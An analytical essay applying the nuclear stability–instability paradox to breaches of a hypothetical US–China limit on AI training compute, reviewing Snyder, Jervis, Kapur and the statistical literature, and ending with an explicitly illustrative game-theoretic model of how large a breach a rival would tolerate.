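# The Stability–Instability Paradox and Cheating on Mutual AI Restraint

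## Mutual AI restraint and the problem of punishing a breach

Mutual AI restraint is an arrangement, written or tacit, in which rival states each keep their AI development below agreed limits. Most discussion of it concerns the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, which have no such limits in force between them. Its advocates fear that the most capable AI systems could do catastrophic harm, and that rivals who race will build those systems before anyone knows how to control them. Racing means developing frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) as fast as possible, without agreed limits, to get or stay ahead of a rival.

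No world government exists to enforce an agreement on mutual AI restraint, so each side would have to rely on its own means of responding if the other cheated. In nuclear strategy, the stability–instability paradox is the claim that stable deterrence of all-out war makes lower-level aggression safer and so more likely. If two states dread an AI race the way nuclear powers dread nuclear war, small-scale cheating on an AI agreement might become safe for the same reason.

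### Why rivals might agree to a training limit

A government can slow its own AI industry unilaterally, but it then risks falling behind. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute starts from this problem in *The Closing Window* (2026). He thinks governments may one day judge frontier AI development too dangerous to continue. He concludes that almost any lasting restraint would need international verification, because a state will hold back for long only if it can see its rivals doing the same.

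The fear of falling behind is easy to find in Washington. Even Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and called in September 2026 for a deliberate slowing of frontier AI, warned that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian recounts asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and US policies seemed to Qian to imply that a larger lead is always better. These conversations are weak evidence of what the government would do, but if no lead ever feels sufficient, restraint will have to bind the rival as well.

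Two states can therefore both want a limit and both feel tempted to break it. Each may prefer a world where both hold back to a world where both race, and like best of all a world where only the other holds back. (A state that feared its own advanced models as much as its rival's would feel less of this temptation.)

The usual proposal is a training limit, a ceiling on the computing power that a developer may use to train one AI model. Training produces the model, and inference is running the finished model to get answers. Training is the better target for a treaty because it needs far more hardware. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI computation), while a single cluster of only a few can run it. It is also far easier to prevent a dangerous model than to take it back, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival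 that every copy of a trained model is gone.

Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement along these lines in 2025, which Barnett summarises. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power. To enforce the ban, they would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, where hardware mechanisms would check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. They would also track chip production so that new chips went only to monitored sites. Each state would apply these rules at home and let other states verify its compliance. People could keep using existing AI systems.

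The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods let developers build more capable models without exceeding the ceiling on computing power. Barnett cites estimates that such methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the slowest of those rates, after two years a training run at exactly the legal limit would produce a model that would once have needed nine times the limit. At the fastest, the figure is 3,600 times. Unless the research stops too, or negotiators keep lowering the ceiling, the ceiling will soon have no practical effect.

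### What a breach could look like

A breach is AI development beyond the agreed limit. Its size, x, ranges from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (one side races while the other complies). Most of the problems arise with small breaches, where x is close to 0.

The simplest small breach is a training run that uses somewhat more computing power than the agreement allows. A laboratory in a monitored data centre might exceed the limit by a tenth, perhaps while disguising part of the training as ordinary inference. Monitoring has to distinguish training from inference without exposing everything else on the chips, and Barnett warns that a state might learn to subvert it. If states stopped trusting the monitoring equipment altogether, they could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power, but they would also lose the benefits of running existing models.

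An undeclared cluster is harder to find. A state could stockpile chips before the agreement took effect, buy smuggled ones, or keep some in military data centres that it refuses to open. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which would help inspectors. But hidden chips would put the agreement at risk if there were enough for one large training run, however small a fraction of the total they were.

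Forbidden research could be the hardest breach to detect. Suppose a secret laboratory finds a way to train models with a third of the usual computing power. Its government could then train a model exactly at the limit and get the same result as openly using three times the limit, without any surplus chips for inspectors to count. Barnett suggests that states could track researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can currently advance the frontier, so others might notice if they disappeared into a secret programme. That check would be far less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves.

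Barnett spends much of his paper on whether states could detect such breaches. The problem that concerns nuclear theorists arises once both sides know of a breach and the wronged state must decide how to respond.

### A punishment that falls on both sides

Barnett thinks a restraint regime probably needs credible deterrence, meaning that states must believe others will detect violations and that consequences will follow. The simplest consequence is that the wronged state drops its own limits and resumes racing. Any state can do this without a court or help from third countries. The punishment also fits the offence, because the cheater hoped to gain on a rival that kept to its limits.

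If a state accepted limits because it thought an unrestrained race was dangerous, punishing a breach by racing would bring that danger back. The punisher would be at risk as well as the cheater, since catastrophically dangerous AI built in any country would, as Barnett says, threaten the whole world. Racing would also not undo the breach, because the cheater would still have its model and could not prove that it had deleted it even if it wanted to.

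A state might learn that its rival has trained one model with a tenth more computing power than the limit allows. If it ignores the breach, it falls slightly behind, but if it responds by racing, it loses the agreement and whatever safety the agreement provided. A government that believes its own warnings about a race may well accept the small loss. A rival that knows this has little to fear from a small breach. This last point is an inference from Barnett's premises and does not appear in his paper.

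The threat lacks credibility in the narrow sense that the threatener would not want to carry it out once the breach has happened. The severity of the threatened act does not by itself make a threat credible. If a passenger threatens to grab the wheel and crash the car unless the driver turns the radio down, the driver can safely leave the music on, because the passenger would die too. A state might still choose to race over a small breach to discourage the next one, so the conclusion is less secure where breaches repeat.

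Barnett also sees a problem of will but is more hopeful. He writes that in extreme cases states might have to use military force to disrupt a violator's AI development, and that leaders might be reluctant to do so. Still, he argues, leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI industry would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. That is plausible when the punishment stops a dangerous project, but the argument does not apply to a return to racing, which starts a second one. A government that is more worried about AI is less likely to want that second project, so its threat to race is less credible.

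### Where Washington and Beijing stand in December 2026

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, he and Donald Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both. Ben Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

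Trump ruled out slowing down almost at once, telling reporters on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead over China at a year or more and said the country in the lead has no reason to open up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that the modest September results might be nearly the most the relationship would allow.

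On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also confirmed the plan for a direct alert channel and warned that the countries' interests would not always coincide. The measures he listed all concern how developers test and supervise models, and none limits the size of the models they may train.

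Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that the technology always remains under human control, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). That account contains no call from Xi to slow development.

The next day in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super", a change of tone from September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. At the same press conference he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*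 (2026), which cites CBS News. VOA reported that he has also declared American opposition to anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

One understanding from Shenzhen resembles a rule. Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. So even the firmest commitment on record gives neither side a way to establish a breach.

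The newest reports, from early December, describe a forum in Hong Kong where senior Chinese AI figures rejected calls from Amodei and from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to slow frontier development. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gao and his colleagues were not speaking for the Chinese government. They favoured cooperation on safety and wanted the incident channel used, but the status of both the channel and the dialogue had become unclear, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again on 14 and 15 December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

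### The question

Suppose the two governments agreed on a training limit, each convinced that an unrestrained race would be a catastrophe and aware that the other thought so too. That shared conviction would be the best reason to sign, but it might also make small breaches safe. Each side might know that the other would not respond to a slightly oversized training run or a modest hidden cluster by starting the race they both dread. If so, how large could a breach grow before it was no longer safe?

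No known publication explicitly applies the stability–instability paradox to breaches of AI training limits. Nuclear theorists have developed the paradox, and Barnett and others have described what a training limit would involve, but connecting the two relies on analogy. The comparison between a race and a war is the weakest part of that analogy. Hardly anyone expects to win an all-out nuclear war, whereas a president who says "whoever wins SI wins" plainly thinks an AI race can have a winner.

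## The stability–instability paradox in nuclear strategy

The paradox began as an argument about Europe during the Cold War. In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder proposed that as the superpowers became safer from nuclear war, because neither could win one, smaller wars between them became more likely. Other scholars have since applied his idea to Pakistan, North Korea and Russia. They disagree about how it works and whether it works at all, which matters for extending it to AI.

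### How nuclear stability could make smaller wars safer

Snyder reasoned from mutual vulnerability, which Masahiro Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, describes as a situation in which neither side can destroy enough of the other's nuclear weapons to escape a catastrophic reply. For both societies to be vulnerable in this way, the weapons themselves have to be hard to destroy. If a state has 1,000 warheads and an enemy destroys 950 of them in a surprise attack, the remaining fifty could still destroy the attacker's fifty largest cities. If both sides can count on something like this, neither gains by striking first.

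In the 1950s the United States worried that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy its bomber force, and it planned to attack at the first sign that Moscow was preparing to. The Soviet Union adopted a similar doctrine in the 1960s. Each side had a reason to attack early because the other side had one. The economist Thomas Schelling, who did the most to develop the idea of nuclear stability, wrote that perhaps the main motive for starting a total war was "the fear of being a poor second for not going first". Weapons that could survive an attack removed much of that motive, because a government that can retaliate afterwards does not need to hurry.

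Western planners assumed that the Soviet Union and its allies had the stronger conventional forces in Europe. To deter an invasion of Western Europe, the Eisenhower administration announced a strategy of Massive Retaliation in 1954, under which the United States would answer even a conventional attack with nuclear strikes on the Soviet homeland. This threat became less credible once the Soviet Union could reply in kind, because carrying it out would have been suicidal.

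If a Soviet leader invaded at that point and his armies broke through, the American president would have to choose between losing Western Europe and starting a war that would destroy the United States. The president would prefer to lose Western Europe, and the Soviet leader could work this out in advance. Nuclear weapons would then protect each homeland and little else, so the side with the stronger army could use it almost as if nobody had the bomb. Snyder wrote that if neither side can disarm the other and both know it, "they will be less inhibited about initiating conventional war". He expected them to be less inhibited about limited nuclear strikes too.

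Kurita quotes a related complaint that Albert Wohlstetter and Stephen Prowse made near the end of the Cold War. They wrote that the usual idea of stability covered only wars that begin because one side wrongly expects an attack, although states also attack because they want something.

### What the argument needs

Snyder's conclusion depends on four conditions.

1. Each side could still devastate the other after suffering any attack.
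2. Each side knows that this is true of both.
3. Both sides can tell a small conflict from the opening of an all-out war.
4. A small conflict becomes an all-out war only if one side decides that it should.

Snyder stated the conditions about retaliation and knowledge explicitly and left those about telling conflicts apart and controlling them implicit. An aggressor who might start a nuclear war by accident, or whose border raid might be mistaken for the start of one, has much the same reason to be careful as before.

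Both superpowers could certainly retaliate, but neither was satisfied with that. The United States kept seeking ways to destroy Soviet weapons before launch, and limited nuclear options that would make its threats believable again. The Soviet Union saw this as preparation for a first strike and sought the same abilities. These efforts fed the arms race, though Kurita thinks it debatable whether they ever made a first strike more tempting, since both sides had so many warheads.

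It was much less clear that leaders could tell a limited conflict from a general one. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* examines a memo that Schelling sent President Kennedy in July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin. The city lay deep inside East Germany, and the United States could not have held it by conventional means. Schelling advised that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to frighten the Soviet leadership rather than win the battle, and that the United States should be ready to launch a demonstration strike on Soviet territory. Soviet commanders who detected the explosion would have had to guess whether it was a signal or the start of a general war, and they might have guessed wrong.

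Paul Nitze, a senior American defence official, doubted that a nuclear war could be kept under control. If the United States used three weapons, he said, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would then hit them with twelve. Sooner or later somebody would decide that a full first strike was the sensible course. Nobody has ever fought such a war, so his objection does not show that escalation would have followed this pattern, but an aggressor in 1961 could hardly have been confident that it would not.

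The argument also needs an aggressor that wants what a small war could gain, because mutual vulnerability only gives states the opportunity. Scholars disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever wanted to overturn the settlement in Western Europe.

### Jervis and the fear of losing control

The American political scientist Robert Jervis helped to develop the paradox and then rejected its practical conclusion. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), he argued that stable nuclear deterrence does not make conventional war more likely. According to *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021), his reason was that the attacker could not be sure that "the situation would remain under control".

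Jervis's argument holds even if the risk of nuclear war is small. Suppose the attacker would gain 1 from a conquest and lose 1,000 in an all-out nuclear war. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear war is below about one in a thousand. An army invading West Germany, with nuclear weapons on both sides of the front and frightened governments behind them, could hardly expect the risk to be that low. Schelling had already based a strategy on this point, arguing that a state that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still threaten to take steps that might start one by accident.

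The objection is weaker against very small conflicts. A patrol that crosses a border and exchanges fire for an hour might carry a one-in-a-million chance of nuclear war. On the same numbers, it would be worth doing for a gain of more than a thousandth of a conquest. So Jervis could be right about invasions while some minor aggression remained safe. How much would depend on how quickly the danger rises with the size of the conflict, which there is no good way to measure.

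Western strategists split over the same issue. Charles Glaser, whose classification Kurita uses, sorted them into three schools:

- The damage limitation school wanted to escape mutual vulnerability by combining strikes on Soviet missiles with defences at home, so that a nuclear threat would be believable again.
- The military denial school accepted mutual vulnerability and wanted a range of limited nuclear options with which NATO could stop an invasion.
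- The punitive retaliation school thought nothing more was necessary, because even a slight risk of all-out war would deter the Warsaw Pact.

The first two took Snyder's worry seriously, and the punitive retaliation school reasoned much as Jervis did.

The Warsaw Pact never invaded Western Europe. Kurita counts this against Snyder's version of the paradox, and notes that many Americans at the time believed their nuclear forces were helping to prevent an invasion even though using them would have been suicidal. The absence of an invasion is consistent with Jervis's account, but also with a Soviet Union that never wanted to invade and with NATO armies strong enough to make it hesitate. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* points out that both alliances spent enormous sums on conventional forces every year, and argues that no state in the Cold War expected its opponents to show the restraint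 that theorists had predicted.

Leaders behaved as if conventional forces still mattered between nuclear powers. During the Berlin crises the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, warned an American visitor that Moscow would answer one division in Germany with two. In 1962 Kennedy put a naval quarantine around Cuba and threatened air strikes and an invasion. *Threading the Needle* (2025), which collects these cases, concludes that nuclear powers have often used conventional threats to get their way in nuclear crises. Neither Khrushchev nor Kennedy seems to have thought nuclear weapons made conventional force useless. They may well have thought using it was dangerous and hoped the other side would see it as even more dangerous.

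### Kapur and the weaker aggressor

From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, scholars discussed the paradox mainly in connection with India and Pakistan. Both countries probably had usable nuclear weapons by the late 1980s, and both tested them openly in May 1998. Meanwhile, Pakistan increased its support for insurgents and terrorists in India and its attacks along the Line of Control, the de facto border in disputed Kashmir. Many writers saw this as an example of Snyder's paradox, with nuclear weapons preventing a large war but allowing smaller ones.

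S. Paul Kapur argued that Snyder's explanation does not fit South Asia. In Snyder's Europe, the aggressor had the stronger army. Pakistan has the weaker one, with less than a fifth of India's overall military capabilities on the index that Bailo and Goldsmith use. If nuclear escalation really were unlikely, India could answer a Pakistani raid with its whole army and win, which would give Pakistan good reason not to attack. Kapur concluded instead that Pakistan can risk small attacks because a large Indian counterattack might well lead to nuclear war, and India knows this.

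Snyder, Jervis and Kapur can all seem to describe the same effect, so it helps to distinguish which side is stronger from how dangerous a conventional war would be.

| | A conventional war would probably stay conventional | A conventional war could well turn nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| **The aggressor has the stronger army** | It can attack, since the defender's nuclear threat is empty (Snyder) | It holds back, for fear of losing control (Jervis) |
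| **The aggressor has the weaker army** | It holds back, since the defender would win the war that followed | It can attack in small ways, since the defender dares not use its full strength (Kapur) |

The danger of escalation therefore helps whichever side would lose a conventional war, because it restrains the stronger side whether that side wants to attack or defend itself. So a government must know which side is likely to start small attacks before it can tell whether reducing the danger of escalation will prevent them.

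Kapur's account has to explain why India would believe that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons when India could destroy Pakistan in return. Kurita gives the usual answer, that a state facing defeat in a conventional war may be fighting for its existence, and nuclear use could then be rational even though it invites a devastating reply. The threat is easier to believe from a weaker state that might be overrun than from a strong state that has lost a border post.

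This protection is limited because Pakistan does not want a nuclear war either, so it cannot plausibly threaten one over every Indian response. Kurita thinks it would be especially hard to deter a counterattack that roughly matches the original attack in kind and seriousness. Repeated exchanges could also grow into a conventional war that the weaker side would lose, so he expects weaker aggressors to prefer local probes, the use of paramilitary forces and proxy groups, or attacks on a rival's minor partner.

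Robert Powell turned much of this into a formal model in 2015. As Bailo and Goldsmith describe it, a nuclear-armed challenger chooses how much conventional force to use against a nuclear-armed defender. More force improves the challenger's chance of winning if the war stays limited, but it also raises the chance that the war goes nuclear. The defender then decides whether to respond in a way that adds to that risk. Powell defines each side's resolve as the highest risk of all-out nuclear war it would accept to prevail.

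In Powell's model, a strong challenger that cares less than the defender about the dispute uses less force as the danger of escalation rises, and eventually does not attack at all. A weak challenger that cares more than the defender will use force that it would not have risked in a world without nuclear weapons, because the danger keeps the stronger side from using its full strength. Powell thought Pakistan was this kind of challenger in Kashmir. Military strength is not the only factor in his model, since a weak state that cared little about Kashmir would have little reason to take the risk.

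### The Kargil War

Scholars argue over the Kargil War of 1999 more than any other case. A year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani forces took up positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control. India fought to drive them out but did not cross the line.

Snyder's reasoning implies that Pakistan could start a border war because a conventional war of any size was unlikely to turn nuclear. Kapur's explanation is that Pakistan could start one because India would fear that a larger war might turn nuclear. Pakistani leaders could not have believed both, so the two explanations cannot both be right about Kargil. Snyder's is weaker here because it does not explain India's restraint. If India had not feared escalation, it could have sent its stronger army across the Line of Control. Jervis's reasoning explains the restraint well enough but explains the attack less well,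 unless Pakistan thought its operation was too small to be dangerous.

Accounts conflict on why India held back at Kargil. Kapur quotes V.P. Malik, then India's army chief, who said that political leaders wanted international support and thought restraint would win it. Sumit Ganguly finds this implausible because the public was angry, an election was approaching and the government had few scruples about using force. He infers that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were the main reason. *Restraining Kargil* (Gerchicoff, 2013) likewise concludes that nuclear deterrence best explains why the conflict did not become a full-scale war.

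Malik's testimony is a problem for Kapur's explanation, which requires Pakistan to have expected India to be afraid. Pakistan could have been right that India would hold back but wrong about the reason. The evidence about Pakistani thinking is also thin. Kapur cites Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, who said that Pakistan saw its nuclear capability as a deterrent to war with India because a conventional war could turn nuclear. Bailo and Goldsmith reply that Pakistan could have believed in its deterrent without feeling free to attack, and that Bhutto was not in power during the Kargil War. They doubt that the available evidence can settle either question.

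Pakistan had also sponsored low-level violence against India long before it had the bomb, so Kargil alone cannot show that nuclear weapons caused the aggression. This does not refute Kapur, whose argument requires only that nuclear weapons increased Pakistani aggression.

Estimates of the death toll at Kargil differ enough that it is unclear whether the conflict counts as a war. Political scientists often set the threshold at 1,000 battle deaths. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program puts Kargil above that line, while the University of Alabama's *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets* gives a low estimate of 352 deaths for both sides together. If the low figure is right, Kargil is a good example of the minor conflict that nuclear weapons are supposed to permit, but if the high one is right, it is also a war between two nuclear states, which those weapons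 are supposed to prevent.

### What the statistics show

Some political scientists have studied the paradox by counting conflicts. Robert Rauchhaus's *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) did this for all pairs of states in the world, separating minor disputes from wars and comparing pairs in which both states, one state or neither had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war fell steeply, but the two sides took more risks in low-level disputes. Rauchhaus read this as support for the paradox. When only one state had them, disputes and wars were both more likely.

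*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller 2015) re-ran the analysis from an earlier study, which had implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Using the same data and code, it found that they are not significantly less likely to fight a war, nor significantly more or less aggressive at low levels of conflict.

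Part of the difference came from a computational error that, according to Bell and Miller's (2013) separate account of the replication, had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. The figure should have looked suspicious anyway. Bailo and Goldsmith count only 1,115 pair-years (one pair of states observed for one year) between 1954 and 2010 in which both states had nuclear weapons. Even if none of those years had contained a war, the record would be too short to distinguish a thousandfold reduction in risk from a millionfold one.

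The error concerned wars. The two studies differ on smaller conflicts because Bell and Miller accounted for how often each pair of states had fought before it got nuclear weapons. Suppose two enemies clash twice a decade both before and after they get nuclear weapons. They clash more often than the average pair, since most pairs of states never clash, but no more often than they did before. India and Pakistan fought wars in 1965 and 1971, before either had a nuclear arsenal, and any study that ignores this history will attribute some of the effects of an old rivalry to nuclear weapons.

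Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict between nuclear and non-nuclear states. They think this is most likely because a state's interests expand after it gets the bomb, bringing it into conflict with countries it had never fought before. They found little sign that states use nuclear weapons as a shield for attacking stronger opponents. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* later challenged the finding of increased conflict, arguing that it depended on treating all pairs of states as comparable. With other methods, the emboldening effect was less robust, but a deterrent effect held up.

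Bailo and Goldsmith criticise Rauchhaus, and Bell and Miller, on similar grounds. In their own data for 1954 to 2010, the results depend heavily on which comparison is made. The conflict score in the last column is 0 for a year without a militarised dispute and rises with hostility and deaths.

| States with nuclear weapons | Pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
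| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Pairs of nuclear states appear about 25 times as prone to conflict as pairs without nuclear weapons, but five of the 44 nuclear pairs, led by India and Pakistan, account for roughly 85 per cent of the group's total conflict score. The other 39 average about 0.04, the same as pairs with one nuclear state. Many of those 39, such as France and Britain, would be very unlikely to fight under any circumstances. The non-nuclear pairs are also a poor comparison group, because most are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have no reason to fight and little means of doing so.

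Bailo and Goldsmith used a method called synthetic control to estimate what three rivalries would have been like without nuclear weapons on both sides. For India and Pakistan, they searched for a weighted mixture of other hostile pairs that matched the two countries' record before 1990, the year to which they date Pakistan's arsenal. The best match was about 57 per cent Egypt and Israel, 32 per cent Greece and Turkey and 11 per cent Nicaragua and Costa Rica, with a trace of Chile and Argentina. They then compared the real pair with the mixture after 1990.

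Conflict between India and Pakistan rose sharply after 1990, while the comparison mixture hardly changed. This is the study's best statistical evidence for the paradox, but it is weakened by the fact that scholars study India and Pakistan so much because the two seem to fit the paradox. The Kashmir insurgency, which Bailo and Goldsmith date to 1987, also began before the period in which they look for an effect, so the rise may partly reflect a conflict that was already growing for other reasons.

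China and India showed no such rise after 1988, when India acquired its weapons. Both the real pair and its mixture stayed close to zero. Bailo and Goldsmith think Powell's model can explain this, since neither country cared enough about their border dispute for nuclear weapons to make much difference. The data stop in 2010, so they don't cover the border crises of 2017 and 2020.

North Korea and the United States are harder to explain. Like Pakistan, North Korea is much weaker than its rival and, in Bailo and Goldsmith's judgment, more resolved, so Powell's model implies more conflict. But they found less conflict than in the mixture after 2006, the year from which they date North Korea's usable deterrent. They had only four years of data for this, and they counted only what the two countries did to each other. When a submarine, almost certainly North Korean, sank a South Korean warship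 in 2010, the 46 deaths did not count toward the score because the sailors were South Korean.

That is a serious omission if Kurita is right that weaker aggressors prefer to work through proxies or attack a rival's partners. A study that counts only direct clashes would miss the behaviour that the paradox should make most common. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue that earlier results in the field have been mixed because researchers overlooked indirect conflict. When they add a measure of it, they find that two nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. This is the strongest recent statistical result in favour of the paradox, but it rests on a comparison across large numbers of pairs of states, and such comparisons have misled researchers on this subject before.

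### How firmly the record supports the paradox

The broad claim that nuclear weapons generally lead rivals to fight more small conflicts has weak support. Bell and Miller found no such effect once they allowed for past hostility. Bailo and Goldsmith tested three rivalries, and only the one between India and Pakistan fit the claim. There are so few nuclear rivalries, however, that these studies could easily have missed a modest effect. Atwell and Logan may have found one by looking where it would be easier to detect.

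A narrower claim is more plausible. A nuclear state that wants to change the status quo, and cares more about the issue than its rival does, can sometimes get away with limited aggression because the rival fears that a strong response would escalate the conflict. Pakistan's conduct since 1990 fits this fairly well, although the evidence of what Pakistani and Indian leaders thought is still poor. The fear in that case is the one Kapur describes, of a war that runs out of control. Snyder's argument, which relies on confidence that nuclear war would not happen, has much less support, because the invasion it allowed for never came.

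The rivalry between the United States and China may be the exception. According to Kurita, it is the only current nuclear rivalry in which scholars have invoked the paradox even though the challenger is not clearly the weaker state. In this respect it resembles the Cold War Europe that Snyder described more than it resembles Kashmir, so the evidence from Kashmir is a poor guide to it.

Kurita also doubts that the leeway for small aggression would go unchallenged. He expects the victim to look for limited military options and the aggressor to respond, until the risk of nuclear use rises and strategic stability begins to suffer. He presents this as a hypothesis derived from theory and says it still needs to be tested with case studies.

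## When a small breach goes unanswered: a worked model

No two states have ever had a mutual limit on AI training, so the nuclear record cannot show how large a breach a rival would let pass. A small model can at least show what the answer depends on. The model below is illustrative and does not come from a published source. Its numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

### The victim's choice

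Two states have agreed on a training limit, and one of them, the cheater, commits a breach of size x. The victim finds out and can either tolerate the breach and keep complying, or race.

If the victim tolerates the breach, it falls behind. Let V be what it loses in relative position when a full breach (x = 1) goes unanswered, so that a breach of size x costs it Vx. The breach also makes a catastrophe more likely for everybody. Suppose a full breach adds q to the probability of catastrophe, and each side counts a catastrophe as a loss of L. A breach of size x then adds an expected loss of qxL, and the whole cost of tolerating it is

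Vx + qxL

If the victim races, it draws level with the cheater and loses no relative position, but with both sides racing, the probability of catastrophe rises by r. The victim's expected loss from racing is therefore rL, whether the breach was large or small.

Take V = 300, L = 1,000, q = 0.1 and r = 0.2. A breach of 0.1 costs the victim 30 in relative position and 10 in added danger, or 40 in all. Racing would cost it 200, so it lets the breach pass. A breach of 0.6 would cost it 240, and it would race. The two costs are equal at a breach of exactly 0.5. In general they are equal at

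x* = rL / (V + qL)

Every breach smaller than x* goes unanswered. If the formula gives more than 1, x* is 1, since no breach is larger than a full one.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by L gives r / (V/L + q). As L grows, V/L shrinks and x* rises. So the more both sides fear a race, the more one of them can cheat without starting it, which is the stability–instability paradox applied to AI. Greater fear of catastrophe raises the entire expected loss from racing but only part of the expected loss from tolerating a breach, because the victim's loss of position stays the same.

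### What the cheater stands to gain

A safe breach is not necessarily a tempting one. The cheater gains the position that the victim loses, which is worth Vx, but it also bears the same added danger as everybody else. Its net gain from an unanswered breach is

x(V − qL)

If the victim answers, the cheater enters a race and loses rL. So if cheating is worthwhile at all, the cheater's best choice is the largest breach the victim will tolerate. The table holds V = 300, q = 0.1 and r = 0.2 fixed and varies only the fear of catastrophe.

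| Loss from a catastrophe (L) | Largest unanswered breach (x*) | Cheater's gain from it | Chance of a race that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 | 71 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 100 | 33% |
| 2,000 | 0.80 | 80 | 17% |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

The unanswered range widens down the table, but the cheater's gain rises and then falls. When L is low, the victim is quick to race, so the cheater can take only a little. When L is high, the cheater could take a great deal but fears its own breach nearly as much as the victim does. With these numbers, the gain peaks at a middling L of about 1,240, where it is 103.

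The last column allows for a cheater that is unsure how the victim will react. Jervis's point about losing control applies here too, since a government that discovers a hidden cluster might race out of anger or alarm even when patience would serve it better. At L = 1,000, the cheater's best breach would stop being worthwhile if it saw a one in three chance of such a reaction. At L = 2,000, a one in six chance would be enough. Greater fear of a race therefore makes a breach safer against a calm victim, but it also means that a smaller chance of an angry or alarmed reaction is enough to deter the cheater.

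A given amount of doubt also does more to deter small breaches than large ones. At L = 1,000, a breach of 0.1 would gain the cheater only 20, and a 9 per cent chance of a race would cancel that. But a government is presumably much less likely to start a race in anger over a slightly oversized training run than over a secret programme half the size of an all-out race. Whether doubt protects the agreement depends on how fast that likelihood falls as breaches get smaller, which nobody can measure.

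### When even a full breach goes unanswered

In the table, the victim starts to tolerate a full breach at the same L at which cheating stops being worthwhile, but only because of the numbers chosen. The victim leaves a full breach unanswered once L reaches V / (r − q), and cheating is worthwhile until L reaches V / q. These values are equal only if r = 2q.

There is no strong reason to expect that. If two racing programmes were independent sources of danger, each with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19 per cent, close to double. But rivals may cut safety work to keep up with each other, and r would then be well above 2q. If most of the danger came from whichever side reached a certain capability first, a second racer would add little, and r would be nearer to q.

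Suppose r rises to 0.4 and everything else stays the same. At L = 500, the victim tolerates breaches up to 0.57 and the cheater can gain 143. At L = 1,000, the victim tolerates even a full breach and the cheater gains 200, twice as much as before r rose. The gain then shrinks as L increases, reaching zero at L = 3,000. For any L between 1,000 and 3,000, one state could abandon the agreement entirely and its rival would still do best to comply.

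Game theorists call this situation chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each state would like to be the only one racing, but would rather be left behind than have both race. Whichever state commits to racing first has the advantage, so an agreement in this band could end in a rush to break it.

This is unlike nuclear deterrence, where the threat to answer an all-out attack is easy to believe because a country whose cities have been destroyed has little left to protect by holding back. After a full breach of a training limit, the victim's rival is ahead, but the catastrophe has not happened and may never happen, so the victim still has almost everything to lose by racing. The fear that kept it from answering a small breach can keep it from answering the largest one too. In the band between 1,000 and 3,000, the top level is not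 stable, and only the cheater's fear of what it is building limits the breach.

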